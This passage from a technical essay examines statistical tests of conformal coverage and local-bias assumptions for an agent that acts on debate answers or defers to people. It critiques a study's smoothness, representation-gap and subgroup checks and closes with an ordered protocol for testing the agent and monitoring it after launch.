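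Grouping by set size is especially useful for an agent that acts when the prediction set has one answer, because coverage among single-answer sets is the accuracy of the answers it acts on. In the debates among three models, 4 of the 18 single answers in law were wrong. If single-answer sets had 95% coverage, four or more of the 18 would be wrong about 1% of the time. But law was one of eight subjects, and the significance threshold corrected for eight tests is 0.6%, so this result suggests coverage below 95% but doesn't establish it.

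When nobody knows which groups to check, the operator can search for a badly covered region. A slab contains the cases whose weighted sum of features lies between two limits. *Worst-slab coverage* is the lowest coverage found, over many sets of weights, in any slab that holds at least a chosen share of the cases. Braun and colleagues warn that without enough data, this search exaggerates violations and can find one even when conditional coverage holds. To correct for this, the operator can find the worst slab on one half of the data and measure its coverage on the other.

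The test can miss narrow pockets of low accuracy. The pocket in the earlier example held 1.2% of cases and had 30% accuracy instead of 97%. If a slab must hold at least a tenth of the cases, even one that contains the whole pocket would show about 89% accuracy.

Braun and colleagues' own test uses a classifier to predict misses. Let $Z_i=1$ if the prediction set covers case $i$. If coverage is 90% for every query, no classifier can predict $Z_i$ better on average than a constant forecast of 90%. They therefore train a classifier $h$ on the features of the queries and compare its squared error with that of the constant, using only cases on which $h$ wasn't trained:

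$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\Big[(0.9-Z_i)^2-\big(h(X_i)-Z_i\big)^2\Big].$$

A clearly positive value shows that conditional coverage fails. Its expected value is also a lower bound on the mean squared difference between the true coverage at each query and 90%, although a small sample can overshoot by chance. In the 95/45 example, a perfect classifier would give

$$0.9\times0.05^2+0.1\times0.45^2=0.0225,$$

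or a typical deviation of 15 points. A classifier that couldn't tell hard queries from easy ones would give zero, so a pass may only mean that the features were poor.

A related version estimates the average absolute deviation. In an illustration by Braun and colleagues, this deviation was about 7.6 points for ordinary conformal sets and closer to zero for sets that adapted better to the input. They also found that modern classifiers have much more power than the coverage gap, which their experiments calculated using clusters of similar inputs.

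*Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) also trains a model of coverage, but reports the share of cases whose estimated coverage is below the target and the average shortfall across all cases. With perfect estimates, these would be 10% and 4.5 points in the 95/45 example. Both figures are easy to interpret, but their accuracy depends on the fitted model. Even if coverage were 90% everywhere, noise in the model could put half the cases slightly below the target, so the method ignores tiny deviations. Unlike Braun and colleagues' measure, these figures aren't lower bounds on the true violation.

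### Local bias

Wang and colleagues report two checks of their bias envelope, and neither can show that the envelope is large enough.

The smoothness check compares the difference in correctness between two held-out MMLU-Pro debates with the limit for the distance between them. All of the roughly 2.5 million pairs pass. But the check can't have used the actual outcomes, because every pair with one right and one wrong answer would have differed by 100 points, and the largest limit was 44.5. About a fifth of first-round answers were wrong, so many pairs would have failed.

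The check must therefore use values of a fitted function, and the paper mentions "smoothed values". If the same function produced the envelope, the check compares the function with its own largest changes. It could then fail if the function changed more between held-out debates than between the roughly 830 debates used to measure those changes. But it would not detect a drop in true correctness where the function stays nearly flat, as in the pocket example.

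The limits in this check are also inconsistent with those in the paper's comparison of smoothers. For the same benchmark and round, the limit is 14.9 points for distances below 0.02 in this check, but 12.2 points for distances up to 0.05 in the comparison. A limit can't shrink as the distance grows, so the two figures must come from different fits.

A more useful check would compare the success rate among the nearest few cases with the rate in the wider neighbourhood. In the pocket example, about 12 of the nearest 40 answers would be right, while a 97% success rate would give 39. That difference would be clear even after testing all 3,325 locations. But if the pocket held only four past cases, one of them right, a 97% success rate would produce so few successes about once in 9,500 times. That isn't significant when thousands of locations are tested, so the check would miss small pockets.

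The other check doubles the envelope. At the 15% budget, automation fell from 29.8% to 27.8% on MMLU-Pro and from 74.9% to 72.3% on BIG-Bench Hard, while wrong actions barely changed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the envelope was already well above the true variation. But the loss of automation depends on the envelope's original size and doesn't measure how large the envelope should be.

The effect is small because the system acts only where the envelope is close to zero. With a sampling penalty of 7.6 points and a 90% threshold, it can act after the doubling only if the original envelope was at most 1.2 points. About nine in ten of its actions on MMLU-Pro survived, so their original envelopes must have been this small. Doubling an envelope of 1 point adds only 1 point, far less than the pocket example would require. A collapse in automation would have shown that decisions depend heavily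 on an assumed number, but the small effect shows only that they are insensitive to doubling it.

### The representation gap

Wang and colleagues looked for information missing from the state by training a richer predictor of correctness, which uses the state's two numbers plus the second-highest probability and the entropy. On MMLU-Pro, they measured how far the prediction from the state alone exceeded the richer one. Among acted-on cases, the gap averaged 0.000 and was at most 0.021.

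The assumption limits the gap for every history, so the relevant value is the largest one, which exceeds the reserve of 0.02 by 0.001. Wang and colleagues write that it "does not robustly exceed" the reserve and enter the gap as 0 in their summary of the checks. The excess could easily be noise, but a more serious problem is that the check had little chance of finding a large gap.

As described earlier, the second-highest probability follows exactly from the state, and the entropy is largely redundant. Neither predictor includes the question, its subject, or whether the models changed their positions during the debate. A failure would have shown that even this small amount of extra information matters, but a pass does not show whether anything else in the transcript does.

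The paper also gives the gap with opposite signs in two places. The results table uses the simpler prediction minus the richer one, which matches the one-sided assumption. An appendix reverses the subtraction, and if the researchers computed the gap that way, the result does not test the assumption.

Another of their checks computes the entropy of right and wrong answers in each neighbourhood. The median was 0.14 to 0.27 on the benchmarks where the system acted, which they take as a sign that the neighbourhoods are nearly uniform. But this entropy depends only on the neighbours' success rate, and those values correspond to rates of about 97% and 92%. At a given success rate, the entropy is the same whether the wrong answers are scattered at random or all come from one kind of question.

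Better features would help, but no set of features can settle whether anything else about a run predicts correctness once the state is known. This is a question of *conditional independence*, and Angelopoulos and colleagues discuss in their textbook how hard it is to test. If states never repeat, the two-worlds argument applies again. Data in which other features seem to predict correctness could also come from a long fixed list of runs in which each state determines both the features and the outcome. A test with a false-alarm rate of 5% for every distribution therefore can't detect a real gap more than 5% of the time. Practical tests need an assumption such as smoothness.

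The part of the gap that matters for early stopping is easier to check. The operator can apply the stopping rule to fresh marked runs, let every run finish, and compare the accuracy of the runs the rule would have continued with that of all runs at similar states. In the earlier two-round example, 81% of the continuing runs were right in round 2, compared with 90% of all runs. If the 90% is treated as known, about 85 continuing runs would give an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

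### The subgroup audit

Wang and colleagues also report results for subgroups of their benchmarks, and some look worrying. When the system acted, its accuracy was 73.0% on law questions, compared with 93.9% on MMLU-Pro as a whole. On three BIG-Bench Hard subtasks it was 71% to 81%, compared with 96.4% overall. Wang and colleagues interpret these gaps as a sign that the state predicts correctness less well for these questions.

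But the system didn't use the same rule for every subgroup. The researchers recomputed each budget by multiplying the subgroup's own last-round error by the factor chosen for the whole benchmark. This changed the thresholds drastically:

| Subgroup | Budget | Threshold for acting | Automation rate | Acted-on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.80 | 25% | 74.3% | 73.0% |
| Geometric shapes | 0.72 | 33% | 98.2% | 81.0% |
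| Film recommendation | 0.97 | 8% | 100% | 72.6% |
| Translation errors | 1.19 | below zero | 100% | 71.4% |
| Mathematics | 0.14 | 91% | 0% | undefined |

A budget of 1.19 isn't a probability, and it leads to a threshold that every answer passes. The low accuracies therefore mostly show what happens when an agent acts on nearly every question in a hard subject. In law, the last-round error was about 33%, so acting on every question would have given about 67% accuracy.

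The recomputed budgets also reverse what an operator would want. Hard subgroups get large budgets, so the system acts on almost everything. Six of the ten BIG-Bench Hard subtasks had budgets of 0.02 or less because the models almost never got them wrong, and the system deferred on every question. (One more row must contain a mistake. It gives 47.6% accuracy for questions about dates, but the wrong-action rate in the same row implies about 95%.)

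A separate check appears to keep the pooled rule and only sort its actions by subgroup. Accuracy when the rule acted ranged from 91.5% to 96.8% across MMLU-Pro subjects and from 94.6% to 99.2% across BIG-Bench Hard subtasks. These figures are much more reassuring, but the threshold for passing was only 65% for MMLU-Pro and 70% for BIG-Bench Hard. Always acting after the last round gives 84% and 92% accuracy on the full benchmarks, so a rule could pass without selecting reliable answers.

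Neither audit separates a representation gap from ordinary differences in difficulty, because law debates may end in less certain states. To separate them, the operator could add up the neighbours' success rates for all the law questions on which the system acts, and compare the total with the number it got right. If the number right were clearly lower than the total, that would show that law answers are less reliable than other answers in similar states.

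If a subgroup fails, the researchers suggest a richer state or separate calibration, and they prove a version of their guarantee for each group. But calibrating each subject separately would leave only about 440 past debates to search for law, so the largest neighbourhood the system could use is 256. With the failure probability divided among eight subjects, the bound could not exceed about 87%, so at a 15% budget the system would defer on every law question.

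### An order for running the tests

The cheapest tests should come first, along with those whose failure would make later ones pointless.

1. **Plant a fault.** Copy the calibration data, change right answers to wrong ones in a small region, and rerun each test. If a test still passes, its pass on the real data says nothing about faults of that kind. This needs no new marks.
2. **Check the overall rates on fresh marked runs.** Measure coverage, acted-on accuracy and the wrong-action rate for the finished rule. About 250 acted-on cases can reveal a fall from 90% to 85% in acted-on accuracy.
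3. **Check named groups and single-answer sets.** Choose the groups before looking at the results, keep the same rule for all of them, and correct for the number of tests.
4. **Search for unnamed problems.** Train a classifier to predict misses on half of the data, and test the worst region it finds on the other half.
5. **Test the local assumptions, if the rule needs them.** Compare inner and outer neighbourhoods, and compare continuing runs with all runs at similar states.
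6. **Monitor the inputs after launch.** Run the classifier on new queries and the agent's confidence every day or week, with a correction for repeated testing.
7. **Mark a random sample of actions and deferrals.** Feed the results to a test martingale. At 25 marked cases a day, a five-point fall in coverage would take about ten days to detect with a well-chosen bet.

After a model update, the operator should return to step 2 before letting the new agent act, because the old agent's runs may not show how reliable the new one is.
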